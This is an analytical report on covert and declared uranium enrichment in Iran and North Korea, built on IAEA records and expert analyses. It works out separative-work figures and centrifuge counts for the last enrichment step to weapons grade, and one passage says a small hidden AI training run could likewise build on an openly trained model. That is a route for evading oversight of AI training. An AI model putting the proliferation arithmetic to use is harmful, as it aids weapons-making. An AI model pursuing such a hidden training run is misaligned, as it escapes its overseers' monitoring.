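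Under the detailed arrangements in force from 1976, Iran had to give the IAEA design information on a new plant at least 180 days before it brought in nuclear material. No nuclear material had reached Natanz by February 2003. Iran argued that it was therefore free to excavate, build and install centrifuges for years without reporting anything. The 180-day rule had been the agency's standard text until 1992, when its board asked governments to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Iran did not agree to the change until ElBaradei's visit, and it confirmed its agreement in a letter of February 26, 2003.

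The IAEA did not treat the construction of Natanz as a breach. When it listed Iran's reporting failures in June, it named the uranium imported in 1991 and the places where Iran had stored and processed it, and in November it added the centrifuge tests at Kalaye. These failures made a stronger case against Iran than Natanz would have. Uranium had entered a Kalaye centrifuge in 1999, so even under the 180-day rule Iran had to report the workshop by the first half of that year. That rule set only the latest date, and Iran's underlying agreement called for the information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived.

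Iran's own timetable for the pilot plant also weakens its defense. Officials told ElBaradei in February that the plant would start operating in June, and Iran fed gas into the first centrifuge on June 25, 2003. The 180-day deadline, the only one on which Iran's argument relied, had therefore fallen on December 27, 2002. Iran did not declare the plant until eight weeks later, and it supplied preliminary design information only in May. It would have met the deadline comfortably if the October visit had gone ahead, and it might have started the machines later if the plant had not been exposed.

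An earlier statement is harder to excuse. In July 2000 Iran told the IAEA that a plant at Isfahan would convert uranium ore concentrate into hexafluoride gas for enrichment outside Iran. After Natanz came to light, Iran acknowledged that it meant to enrich the gas at home. Iran says it began its centrifuge work in 1985, so by 2000 it already had a domestic program that might use the gas. Iranian officials may not yet have settled on Natanz when they made the statement. If they had, they were misleading the inspectors about it, not just waiting for a deadline.

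The Isfahan plant is also the best reason to think Iran would eventually have declared the industrial halls. It was to make 200 tonnes of hexafluoride a year, containing about 135 tonnes of uranium. Fifty thousand machines producing reactor fuel at 0.9 SWU each would use about 80 tonnes of that uranium. Inspectors were going to measure the plant's output, and they would have asked where dozens of tonnes a year were going. Iran could not have explained the gap as exports without a foreign recipient to confirm them. It could have avoided the question only by building a second, secret conversion plant.

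The pilot plant did not depend on Isfahan in the same way. A thousand machines could have run for about five months on the gas that Iran had secretly imported in 1991. Iran had already used some of that gas at Kalaye and hidden the fact, so its promise to report the pilot plant in time deserves less trust than its promise about the halls. Most likely, Iran wanted to have a working centrifuge and a finished building by the time it made the declaration, when other governments could no longer easily stop it. In October 2003, Aghazadeh gave a similar motive for Iran's past reluctance to disclose its work, citing its fear of more sanctions.

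In 2007, under pressure from the Security Council, Iran announced that it was going back to the 180-day rule. The IAEA replied that neither side could change the arrangement alone.

### Growth under inspection

Iran ran a ten-machine cascade at the pilot plant from August 19, 2003, and by October it had almost finished a cascade of 164 machines. The drawings it had bought included a design for a cascade of that size. Henderson notes that Pakistan used as many as 164 machines per cascade for the early stages of making weapons-grade uranium, so an inspector cannot tell from a cascade's size alone whether its owner wants fuel or bombs.

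On November 10 Iran suspended enrichment, as it had promised France, Germany and Britain. In September 2005 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran then resumed enrichment, and by April 2006 it had announced uranium enriched to 3.6%. The Security Council ordered it to stop and then imposed increasingly severe sanctions. The Stuxnet computer virus, which most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the centrifuges. Iran kept adding machines despite the sanctions and the attack. The counts below come from the IAEA's 2003 reports and from Iran Watch.

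| When | Centrifuges | Work per year if all the IR-1s ran, at 0.9 SWU each |
|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | just over 100 casings, no gas | none |
| October 2003 | 164-machine cascade nearly ready | about 150 SWU |
| Summer 2013 | more than 18,000 IR-1s and 1,300 advanced machines installed | more than 16,000 SWU |
| 2015 nuclear deal | at most 5,060 IR-1s allowed to run | about 4,600 SWU |
| Late 2023 | several thousand advanced machines added | much more per machine than the IR-1 |

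The machines in place in 2013 could have made enough material for about three bombs a year from natural uranium. Iran also had 9,700 kg of uranium enriched up to 5% and 370 kg enriched up to 20%. The American government later estimated that Iran could have turned these stocks into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months.

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its program in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It could run 5,060 IR-1s for ten years, enough to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium in slightly over a year. For 15 years it could enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and abandoned them all in January 2020. That December, after the killing of Iran's leading nuclear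 weapons scientist, its parliament ordered more of the advanced machines and enrichment to 20%. Iran later enriched to 60%.

Almost all of Iran's growth therefore came after exposure, as Pakistan's did. But for most of that time inspectors were counting Iran's machines and measuring its uranium, so a government that wanted to know whether Natanz was making bomb material could find out, which nobody outside Pakistan could do for Kahuta. Any government that chose to bomb Natanz would also have known where to aim.

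### Two streams after 2003

While the atomic energy organization was building Natanz, another group of Iranians was working on the bomb itself. According to Iran Watch, senior officials in the late 1990s approved the Amad Plan, which was to produce five nuclear weapons by 2004. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist killed in 2020, led it. His staff acquired foreign weapon designs, tested conventional explosives, practiced casting with substitute metals and studied how to fit a warhead onto a missile.

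Iran had no weapons-grade uranium and no chance of producing it on schedule. Enriching enough uranium for five bombs would have taken about 24,000 separative work units (SWU), and in early 2003 Iran did not have one cascade running.

Iran's leaders halted the Amad Plan in late 2003. The exposure of Natanz and the American invasion of Iraq may both have influenced them. They then split the program into an overt part and a covert part. The overt part took everything with a plausible civilian purpose, including Natanz and the heavy-water plant at Arak, and Iran declared these to the IAEA. The covert part preserved weapons knowledge through work such as computer modeling of how a bomb's core would be compressed. The IAEA later traced such work up to 2009. Fakhrizadeh stayed in charge, and Israeli officials estimate that some 70% of the Amad staff eventually moved to an organization he headed.

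This history complicates the size claim. The work that stayed secret would have been small even without a risk of discovery, because designing a weapon takes few people and little equipment. The work that needed thousands of machines had a civilian explanation, so Iran could do it in the open. By November 2003 the IAEA had visited Natanz, Kalaye and the waste stores but had not uncovered the Amad Plan, and it reported that month that it had found no evidence linking the undeclared activities to a weapons program.

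Accounts differ on how far the covert stream went. Iran insists that its program has always been peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments hold that Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003. In *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons*, Albright (2022) sees no evidence that the weapons work ever stopped and describes Iran as keeping itself ready to build weapons on demand. He points to four sites where inspectors found undeclared nuclear material or activities. He links three of them to the Amad Plan and one to the storage of its leftover equipment.

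Iran had also been building a secret enrichment plant for about 3,000 centrifuges at Fordow, near Qom, for years when the leaders of the United States, France and Britain revealed it in September 2009. Such a plant could make only about half a bomb's worth of material a year from natural uranium, but two bombs' worth from the reactor-grade uranium that Natanz was openly producing.

### Open first, secret last

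Fordow would have suited a state that planned to do most of its enrichment in a declared plant and only the last step in a secret one. Pakistan and Iran had built their programs in the opposite order, and the three claims about hidden plants do not cover this approach.

The separative work formula gives the size of the last step. Suppose a plant takes in uranium at 60% and turns out 25 kg at 90%, leaving tails at 20%. The feed is

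F = 25 × (0.90 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) ≈ 44 kg, which leaves W ≈ 19 kg.

The values are V(0.9) ≈ 1.758, V(0.2) ≈ 0.832 and V(0.6) ≈ 0.081, so

SWU ≈ 25 × 1.758 + 18.75 × 0.832 − 43.75 × 0.081 ≈ 56.

For the inspectors' slightly larger significant quantity, the figure is 62 SWU. Either way it is little more than 1% of the work from natural uranium. Starting from reactor-grade material falls between the two:

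| Starting material | Amount needed for 25 kg at 90% | Work | IR-1s needed to do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5.5 tonnes | 4,800 SWU | about 5,300 |
| Uranium at 3.5% | 800 kg | 1,350 SWU | about 1,500 |
| Uranium at 60% | 44 kg | 56 SWU | about 60 |

A single cascade of 164 IR-1s, the size Iran was finishing in October 2003, could do the last step of enrichment for one bomb in four or five months. A real cascade would be less efficient, especially if its shape did not suit such highly enriched uranium, but even at half the efficiency the plant would fit in an ordinary workshop. Advanced centrifuges would shrink it further.

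The 2015 deal had closed this route by limiting Iran's stock of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges. It allowed Iran 300 kg of uranium at 3.67%, less than half of what one bomb needs. After 2019 Iran built up a stock at 60%, which the IAEA estimates at 440.9 kg. Enriching that much from natural uranium takes about 55,000 SWU, and Iran did the work at declared plants that inspectors visited. Enriching the whole stock to 90% would take fewer than 600 more SWU. A pilot plant of a thousand IR-1s could do that in less than eight months, producing enough for ten bombs.

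In 2022, Albright described how Iran could revive the Amad Plan and, late in the process, divert uranium from its inspected stock to a clandestine plant for the final enrichment. He estimated that the first missile warhead would take two years. In a faster variant, Iran would do the weapon work in secret, divert the uranium at the end and have a crude device in six months, betting that other governments could not respond in time. He also argued that Iran's open program reduced its need for secret work, because practicing under a civilian label was less risky than running a hidden site that might be found.

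Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, class Iran as a threshold state, meaning one that could have at least one nuclear device within about three to six months of deciding to build it. They say that such a state tries to gather the means to build a bomb without clearly breaking the NPT, and that it can use its dealings with inspectors to show the world how close it is. They say that it also has secret plans for protecting what it has built and for going further. They quote Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, who in 2024 compared the bomb to a car. Asked whether Iran had made the gearbox, he replied that it had, and the engine too, though each part served its own purpose.

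The size claim can be true of such a state without being very reassuring. Its hidden plant would be small because the declared plants had already done the rest of the enrichment. AI training may allow a similar sequence, with a small hidden run that builds on an openly trained model. Inspectors can guard against the last enrichment step only by monitoring the stock of enriched uranium, and IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on material like Iran's. Inspectors have not made those checks since June 2025.

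### The missing stock

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, the same day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that the United States later joined. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear sites also came under fire in this war, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

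Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed nuclear sites. By November 2026, the only place they had inspected since the June 2025 campaign was the Bushehr power reactor, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The 440.9 kg figure is an estimate for June 13, 2025, the day the bombing started. The IAEA acknowledged in September 2026 that it could not establish how much of the stock remained, in what form or where, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has warned that the stock would be enough for as many as ten bombs, which matches the arithmetic above but assumes that Iran still has all of it and can get at it.

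Grossi stated in March 2026 that the agency believed much of the uranium to be in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In June, *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relayed a CNN report that Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the entrances. American intelligence sources thought this would make the material harder to remove or destroy, and could help Iran claim that it had no access to the uranium either. If Iran has buried the stock, it would have to dig it out before it could finish enriching it, and satellites might see the digging. But nobody outside Iran has checked that all of the uranium is there.

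American officials express more confidence than the inspectors do. i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026) reports that on December 6, 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe claimed that the United States knew exactly where Iran's enriched uranium was. PBS News' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026) reports a similar claim, that American intelligence knows exactly what Iran is doing with its nuclear program. Less than three weeks earlier, Grossi had said that his agency did not know where the material was, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Both men may be right, since an intelligence service can track trucks and tunnels without being able to measure what is inside a canister. But the United States has also offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, which suggests that its knowledge is incomplete.

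The Isfahan enrichment plant is the hardest case to classify as secret or open. Iran has reported it, so it is not covert in the ordinary sense, but the IAEA says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believe it is in the same tunnels as the uranium. If so, Iran may have an enrichment plant and the feed for it in one place, though the bombing or the sealing of the tunnels may equally have made both useless. Inspectors have never seen the plant and have been unable to check the uranium since June 2025. In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss a return to monitoring while President Trump was threatening its nuclear sites, and it reaffirmed that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed.

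Two other sites have drawn suspicion. Pickaxe Mountain, little more than a mile from Natanz, has halls up to 100 meters down in granite. Iran has told the IAEA since 2020 that it intends to do nuclear-related work there, but it denies that any is taking place and has refused to let inspectors in. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States had seen no "real activity" there recently. The second site is near Behjatabad, about 40 miles from both Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes satellite analysis of it by the Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington research group that Albright founded. Construction there started in December 2025, and by late November 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and a perimeter wall. The institute could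 not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair, an analyst at another American research institute, thought the site looked like the Revolutionary Guards' missile bases but that it was too early to tell.

Commercial satellites detected the digging at Behjatabad within a year, so large excavations remain hard to hide in Iran. But the images can't show what the tunnels are for, and a plant of sixty to a few hundred centrifuges doesn't need a tunnel unless its owner expects it to be bombed. Iran ran uranium through centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, for about three years before any inspector got inside.

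## What did North Korea reveal in 2010?

North Korea also got centrifuge technology from Khan, and American intelligence noticed its purchases early, as it had with Pakistan. But outsiders could first confirm a North Korean enrichment plant only when the government chose to show them one. In November 2010, the government took three visitors from Stanford University to a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges, in a complex that inspectors had left only nineteen months earlier.

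### Two decades of denials

In 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020), Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, traces the program to the late 1980s. At the time, North Korea was acquiring vacuum equipment from European companies that were also involved in the enrichment efforts of Iran, Iraq, Libya and Pakistan.

It was harder for North Korea than for Iran to present enrichment as a civilian project. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1992 it agreed with South Korea that neither would develop enrichment technology. In a 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, it froze its plutonium program at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, in return for two large light-water reactors, which run on enriched uranium. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon from November 1994 to December 2002 to monitor five frozen facilities, according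 to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024). Any centrifuge work in those years therefore took place elsewhere.

Khan's help came during the freeze. *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) describes a barter in which Khan supplied P-2 centrifuges, a Pakistani copy of a Urenco design, and Pakistan received Nodong missiles. The P-2 enriches uranium more than twice as fast as the older P-1, which Iran copied. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf wrote in a memoir that Khan delivered 20 P-1s and four P-2s around 2000. Siegfried Hecker, a Stanford professor and former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Hecker, 2010) that Khan also supplied controls and software and trained North Korean specialists at Khan's laboratory.

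Twenty-four machines were only samples, and to build thousands North Korea needed special steel, aluminum and magnets. In late 2001 the CIA reported to Congress that it was trying to buy centrifuge materials in large quantities. In October 2002 American officials confronted the North Koreans with the evidence. They said afterward that the North Koreans had admitted to an enrichment program, but North Korea denied making the admission. That December the CIA estimated that the country could make two uranium bombs a year by the middle of the decade. The Agreed Framework collapsed, and North Korea left the NPT. By 2007 the CIA had lowered its estimate.

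There were also a few physical clues. American officials believed that uranium hexafluoride recovered in Libya had come from North Korea. In 2008 North Korea handed over samples of aluminum tubes and copies of production records as a goodwill gesture, and analysts found traces of highly enriched uranium on them. North Korea might have made that uranium, but the traces could also have come from secondhand Pakistani equipment, as traces found in Iran seem to have come from imported parts.

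North Korean officials kept up the denials on all six of Hecker's earlier trips. In January 2004 one official told a colleague of Hecker's that a centrifuge program had existed in the 1980s and ended in the early 1990s, but the North Koreans soon retracted this.

In 2009 North Korea stopped denying that it had an enrichment program. In April the United Nations condemned a North Korean rocket launch. North Korea responded by quitting multilateral talks and expelling the inspectors, and it announced that it would build its own light-water reactor and make the fuel. In June it publicly admitted to the enrichment program, and in September it wrote to the Security Council that its experimental enrichment had succeeded. Few foreigners took this seriously. A Foreign Ministry official later reminded Hecker that "no one believed us, including you, Dr. Hecker."

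### Inside the centrifuge hall

Hecker returned to Yongbyon on November 12, 2010, with his colleagues John Lewis and Robert Carlin. He had asked to see the enrichment technology and expected a couple of dozen centrifuges. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes a second-floor control room with windows onto two halls, each about 50 meters long and holding three lines of paired centrifuges. The control room had flat screens and LED panels, and Hecker thought it would have fitted into any modern American processing plant, whereas North Korea's plutonium facilities had reminded him of the United States in the 1950s.

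The chief process engineer reluctantly told the visitors that the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades and a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. He said that it enriched uranium to 3.5% on average and that the rotors were made of an alloy containing iron. Hecker took this to mean that the centrifuges were P-2s, which usually have steel rotors.

The engineer's figures are consistent with each other and imply 4 SWU a year per machine, which is about right for a P-2 and compares with less than one for an Iranian IR-1. At that capacity the plant could make more than one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium a year. Hecker estimated that it could make about two tonnes of reactor-grade uranium a year, or up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium if the North Koreans rearranged the cascades. Albright and Brannan (2011) calculated in *Disabling North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Program* that the plant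 would have about twice the output that Natanz had achieved over the previous year.

Hecker could verify very little of this. His hosts hurried the group along and allowed no photographs. The engineer admitted at the outset that he and his colleagues had not wanted to show the plant, but their superiors had ordered them to. They insisted that the plant was running, and Hecker would say only that what he saw was not inconsistent with that.

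Hecker had visited the centrifuge building in February 2008, when it was a disabled workshop for making reactor fuel rods. The North Koreans had since gutted it and given it a bright blue roof visible to satellites. Foreign analysts were watching Yongbyon closely and had already spotted the construction site of the new reactor. Yet, as Hecker pointed out, the centrifuge plant had gone undetected in the middle of the fuel-fabrication site.

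### The inference from speed

The hosts told Hecker that work on the plant had begun in April 2009 and ended a few days before he arrived. The starting date is more reliable than most North Korean statements because American officials were at Yongbyon until that month, confirming that the fuel workshop was still disabled. North Korea therefore fitted out the halls in nineteen months at most.

Hecker didn't believe that this was the whole story. Iran had needed about twenty years to buy, build and run cascades on this scale. In *What I Found in North Korea*, Hecker (2010) writes that North Korea had most likely built the machines and run them for years at another location, then moved them to Yongbyon.

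North Korea almost certainly had some kind of earlier site. Engineers have to learn to make centrifuges that survive at full speed and then to keep a cascade of them stable, and nobody had seen the North Koreans do either. Heinonen (2020), in *North Korea’s Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity*, also concludes that extensive research must have come first, at a still unknown location.

The evidence that all 2,000 machines had run at that site is much weaker. Filling the halls in nineteen months meant installing about 105 centrifuges a month. Iran, once it had experience, averaged about 200 a month between 2006 and 2013. A team that had mastered one or two cascades and stockpiled parts for the rest could have matched North Korea's pace without ever having run a large plant. Hecker allowed for this in his Bulletin article, writing that the cascades "or some subset of them" had probably been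 demonstrated elsewhere first. And if the plant was not yet fully working when he saw it, the pace is easier to explain, because setting up centrifuges in rows is much easier than running them.

So the hidden stage may have been tiny or substantial. Lewis and Lair estimate that the halls Hecker saw contained 12 cascades of 164 machines. At 4 SWU per machine, one cascade would need more than seven years to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium, while all 12 would need about seven months. A small hidden stage would fit the claim that secret plants stay small, but a large one would mean North Korea had already broken that pattern before 2010.

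Outsiders had both overestimated and underestimated the program. The CIA's 2002 estimate implied a plant of a few thousand machines by mid-decade. In October 2010, a month before the visit, Albright and Brannan concluded from North Korea's purchases that it could build at least a pilot plant, but doubted that it was building one with 3,000 centrifuges. Hecker expected less than that. The purchases had revealed the program about nine years before the visit, but not where the machines were or how many North Korea had.

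### Why show the plant?

North Korea said the plant was for making reactor fuel. On July 31, 2010, it had started building a small light-water reactor at Yongbyon, which Hecker estimated would produce 25 to 30 megawatts of electricity. The reactor's first load of fuel would be four tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5%, about two years' output from the new plant. North Korea argued that it had to enrich the uranium itself because UN sanctions prohibited nuclear assistance. Hecker thought the plant probably was for fuel and expected the bomb plant to be somewhere else, since it made little sense to put a bomb plant at a previously inspected site and then invite foreigners in.

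The fuel explanation now looks less credible. The IAEA did not see signs that the reactor had started up until late 2023, and by then North Korea had more than tripled the plant. In September 2024 its state news agency reported that Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, had visited a "production base of weapon-grade nuclear materials" and called for many more weapons.

Hecker believed that North Korea also wanted the world to know what it could do and had picked visitors whom other people would believe. The plant's sophistication made the claim of a 2009 start implausible, so showing it hinted that North Korea had a route to bomb material besides plutonium. The disclosure also changed what North Korea could bargain over. North Korea could defend enrichment as peaceful much more easily than plutonium production, and Hecker expected it to insist on keeping its centrifuges in any future deal.

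He saw a calculated plan, but *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (Crail, 2010) describes something more improvised. Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, visited Yongbyon early that November, and his guides told him about the plant. Foreign Ministry officials in Pyongyang were surprised to hear that the guides had told him. Pritchard urged the officials to show the plant to international inspectors or at least to Hecker, and about ten days later Hecker was in the control room. North Korea may well have planned to reveal the plant eventually and chosen the date because of Pritchard's visit.

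Admitting to the plant had milder consequences for North Korea than declaring Natanz had for Iran, because no inspectors were in the country to follow up. Hecker's group got one hurried tour. North Korea has never reported the plant to the IAEA, which still calls it the "reported" enrichment facility. On the ladder of secrecy, the plant moved from the first rung (unknown) to the fourth (acknowledged) and has stayed there.

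Without inspectors, an acknowledged plant can also supply uranium to a secret one. Albright and Brannan calculated that if the 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon made reactor-grade uranium, a hidden plant with only 1,000 more could turn it into 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for two bombs. Fordow would have allowed Iran to split the work in the same way, except that inspectors were measuring the uranium at Natanz.

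The Yongbyon disclosure is the best support so far for the claim that owners give up secrecy on purpose. North Korea revealed the plant before any foreign government or exile group had publicly exposed it. But the disclosure doesn't show how long a plant of 2,000 centrifuges can stay hidden, because North Korea unveiled this one within days of finishing it.

### The expansion after 2010

Hecker did not expect the plant to grow quickly. He thought North Korea still depended on imports for most of the key materials, so shutting down its illicit purchasing would hold it back. The UN imposed several more rounds of sanctions, but North Korea kept expanding the plant. It had filled a second hall at Yongbyon by 2013 and built an annex between September 2021 and May 2022.

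For years outsiders could only guess what the buildings contained. On September 13, 2024, North Korean state media published five photographs of Kim walking among centrifuges, the first pictures of the program outsiders had seen. In January 2025 they published more from another visit. Lewis and Lair used both sets to estimate the country's capacity, assuming 164 machines per cascade and 4 SWU per machine.

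| Site | Building finished | Centrifuges | SWU a year | Highly enriched uranium a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson, main hall | 2003 | 3,936 | 15,744 | 73 kg |
| Kangson, annex | 2024 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 37 kg |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 2010 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 37 kg |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 2,624 | 10,496 | 49 kg |
| Yongbyon, annex | 2022 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 37 kg |
| Total | | 12,464 | 49,856 | 232 kg |

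The total would be enough for about nine bombs a year at 25 kg each, if every hall were full, working and making weapons-grade uranium. It could also be too low, since 38 North's *First Look at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) identifies the machines in the September photographs as a more advanced design than the P-2s Hecker saw. But a member of Hecker's 2010 group cautioned in 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea's Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024) that direct comparison is difficult because photography was banned during their visit.

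North Korea then built a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, starting construction in December 2024. By June 9, 2025, when the building had just got its roof, Grossi had told the IAEA's board that it resembled the site at Kangson, near Pyongyang. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) describes a large central hall with offices along the sides and ends, a layout similar to Kangson's. Euronews (2026) reported that by April 2026 the site had generators, fuel tanks and cooling units, and that Grossi expected a significant rise in the country's enrichment capacity.

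Satellites had picked out the site within about six months, but the IAEA firmly identified the building only after Kim visited it in June 2026 and state media again published photographs. Agency analysts compared the photographs with satellite images and saw cascades on both floors, according to *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). They judged that the building could hold up to 28 cascades but could not tell how many machines each one had. At 164 machines per cascade, it would hold about 4,600.

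On November 18, 2026, Grossi told the board that builders had started another extension to the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September and finished the outside by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). In 2025, South Korea's unification minister said North Korea had four working enrichment sites, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). North Korea has shown foreigners only one of them.

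### The dispute over Kangson

Kangson accounts for nearly half of the machines in Lewis and Lair's table, and it matters more to the size claim than anything at Yongbyon. North Korea started building there in 2001, soon after Khan's deliveries, and finished the outside of the main building by January 2003. American intelligence reportedly watched the site for over a decade. The public first heard of it in July 2018, when researchers at the Middlebury Institute argued in The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) that North Korea had been enriching uranium there for more than ten years.

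They pointed to the size of the hall, a wall around the site, snow that melted on the roof in winter and regular visits by large trucks. An American government source confirmed that this was the place intelligence agencies called Kangson. Heinonen agreed that the building, at 5,500 to 6,000 square meters, was about the right size for a plant the Khan network designed for Libya. But many North Korean factories have walls and warm roofs. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) noted that the site's function was still in question after years of surveillance.

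Heinonen's 2020 article is the most detailed case against Kangson being an enrichment plant. Early images suggested to him that the building had a heavy second floor, which would be an odd place for centrifuges on concrete pads weighing several hundred kilograms. The hall looked too tall, and he could find no air-conditioning units like those at Yongbyon and Kahuta. A full plant should receive or ship 40 to 60 standard cylinders of uranium gas a year, yet governments that monitored the site had told a UN panel they had seen none. He concluded that Kangson was probably a machine shop making centrifuge parts, though he still thought a second enrichment plant existed somewhere.

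Later evidence has weakened parts of this argument. The 2026 photographs show centrifuges on both levels of the new Yongbyon building, so North Korea does put them on upper floors. The missing cylinders are harder to explain, but the researchers who identified Kangson describe an opening in the main hall large enough for trucks to enter, so workers may have unloaded cylinders under cover.

The September 2024 photographs shifted opinion further. North Korea did not say where it took them, but researchers at Middlebury matched them to the Kangson building and an extension built there earlier that year, according to NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). Some experts still thought Kim had visited Yongbyon or another site. Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* (2024) reported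 that Heinonen saw partitions in the new extension, which suggested to him that it held offices and storerooms, not centrifuges.

The IAEA was slower than the Middlebury group to identify Kangson as an enrichment plant. In August 2024 it said only that the site shared "infrastructure characteristics" with the Yongbyon plant. By June 2025 Grossi was calling it an enrichment plant, and in September 2026 he referred to "the ongoing operation of enrichment facilities at Kangson and Yongbyon". The agency had also seen signs that the Kangson annex started operating in January 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. Grossi's inspectors have not been in the country since 2009, so his judgment relies on much the same satellite images and state photographs as everyone else's. Even so, the photographs match the building in enough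 specific detail that Kangson is probably an enrichment plant today.

It is less clear when Kangson became an enrichment plant. The count of 3,936 centrifuges comes from photographs taken in 2024, and the 2003 date is for the building. North Korea received its sample centrifuges only around 2000, so it could hardly have filled the hall by 2003. Heinonen may even have been right that the site was a machine shop at first, with the cascades installed later. Or Kangson may be the missing earlier site where North Korea learned to run the centrifuges that Hecker saw, in which case the hidden stage was large after all.

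If Kangson was running thousands of centrifuges well before 2018, then North Korea kept a plant that could make about three bombs' worth of uranium a year out of public view for much of that time, and the claim about the size of secret plants is wrong. American intelligence knew where the site was, so one could defend the claim by saying it knew about the plant all along. But after more than a decade of watching, analysts outside government still could not agree on whether the building held centrifuges or the lathes that made parts for them.

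## Does the pattern hold in other states?

Pakistan, Iran and North Korea are weak evidence for a general rule, because people who believe the rule picked them for fitting it. Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, counts 19 countries that have tried to build nuclear weapons, ten of which succeeded, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. A fair test needs more of those 19, including states that hid something large, announced something small or gave up.

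### The plants missing from the record

Pakistan, Iran and North Korea also all carried on for years after the world learned of their programs, and each ended up with thousands of centrifuges. A state that stopped after being discovered has no large open plant, so nobody would cite it as an example of the pattern.

Plants that are still hidden could change the picture in either direction. They are mostly small if growth exposes plants, but a few may be large if some states are good at hiding them. The exposed plants offer only a partial check. If growth were the usual cause of exposure, many of them should have been large when outsiders found them, but Kahuta and Natanz were not, unless buildings and orders count as growth.

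The Nuclear Latency dataset is the closest to a complete list of enrichment and reprocessing plants. To compile it, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, started from the 69 countries that had run a research reactor and required at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, built between 1939 and 2012. A later version, in Fuhrmann (2016), *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, lists 253.

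Fuhrmann and Tkach sort plants into three sizes, following the IAEA. A laboratory plant shows that a method works, a pilot plant usually comes before large-scale production, and a commercial plant produces on an industrial scale. They also code each plant as covert or not. A plant counts as covert if, as far as public records show, its owner began it without the international community's knowledge. The data file also has a third secrecy code, which *data-raw/nl_1.2.R*, a script that converts the file for statistical software, treats as missing.

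About 40% of the plants that Fuhrmann and Tkach count are laboratories, and the rest are split evenly between pilot and commercial plants. Twenty-one of the 31 countries in their data built at least one plant in secret, and they think all 21 arguably had a weapons program. They report size and secrecy separately, so their published totals do not show how many of the covert plants were large.

Even a count of covert plants by size would be a weak test, because the dataset doesn't record when a plant became known. In *nl_1.2_df*, a copy of the 253-plant version, six of the 20 columns hold dates, all for construction or operation. If a state began a plant in secret and expanded it after exposure, as Pakistan did with Kahuta, the plant has one row and one size. A plant that moves gets a new row, so Kalaye and Natanz count as two plants.

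A bigger problem is that plants with only civilian uses tend to be open from the start, and fueling reactors takes far more enrichment than making bombs. Open plants would therefore be larger on average even if large plants were easy to hide. Testing whether size itself ends secrecy would require comparing military plants with one another, but the United States and Russia alone built nearly 40% of those.

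Not every small plant is secret. The dataset lists Australia's centrifuge laboratory at Lucas Heights as open, for example. A government may also benefit from being open about a small plant. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) found that states with open laboratory-scale plants tended to receive more cooperative overtures from the United States, though this correlation could also mean that friendly states have less to hide.

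Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge that they may have missed some plants. They think the press has a fairly good record of finding secret ones, and that any they missed were most likely built recently by a state already under suspicion, such as Iran, though nobody can check this.

### Do bigger programs give more away?

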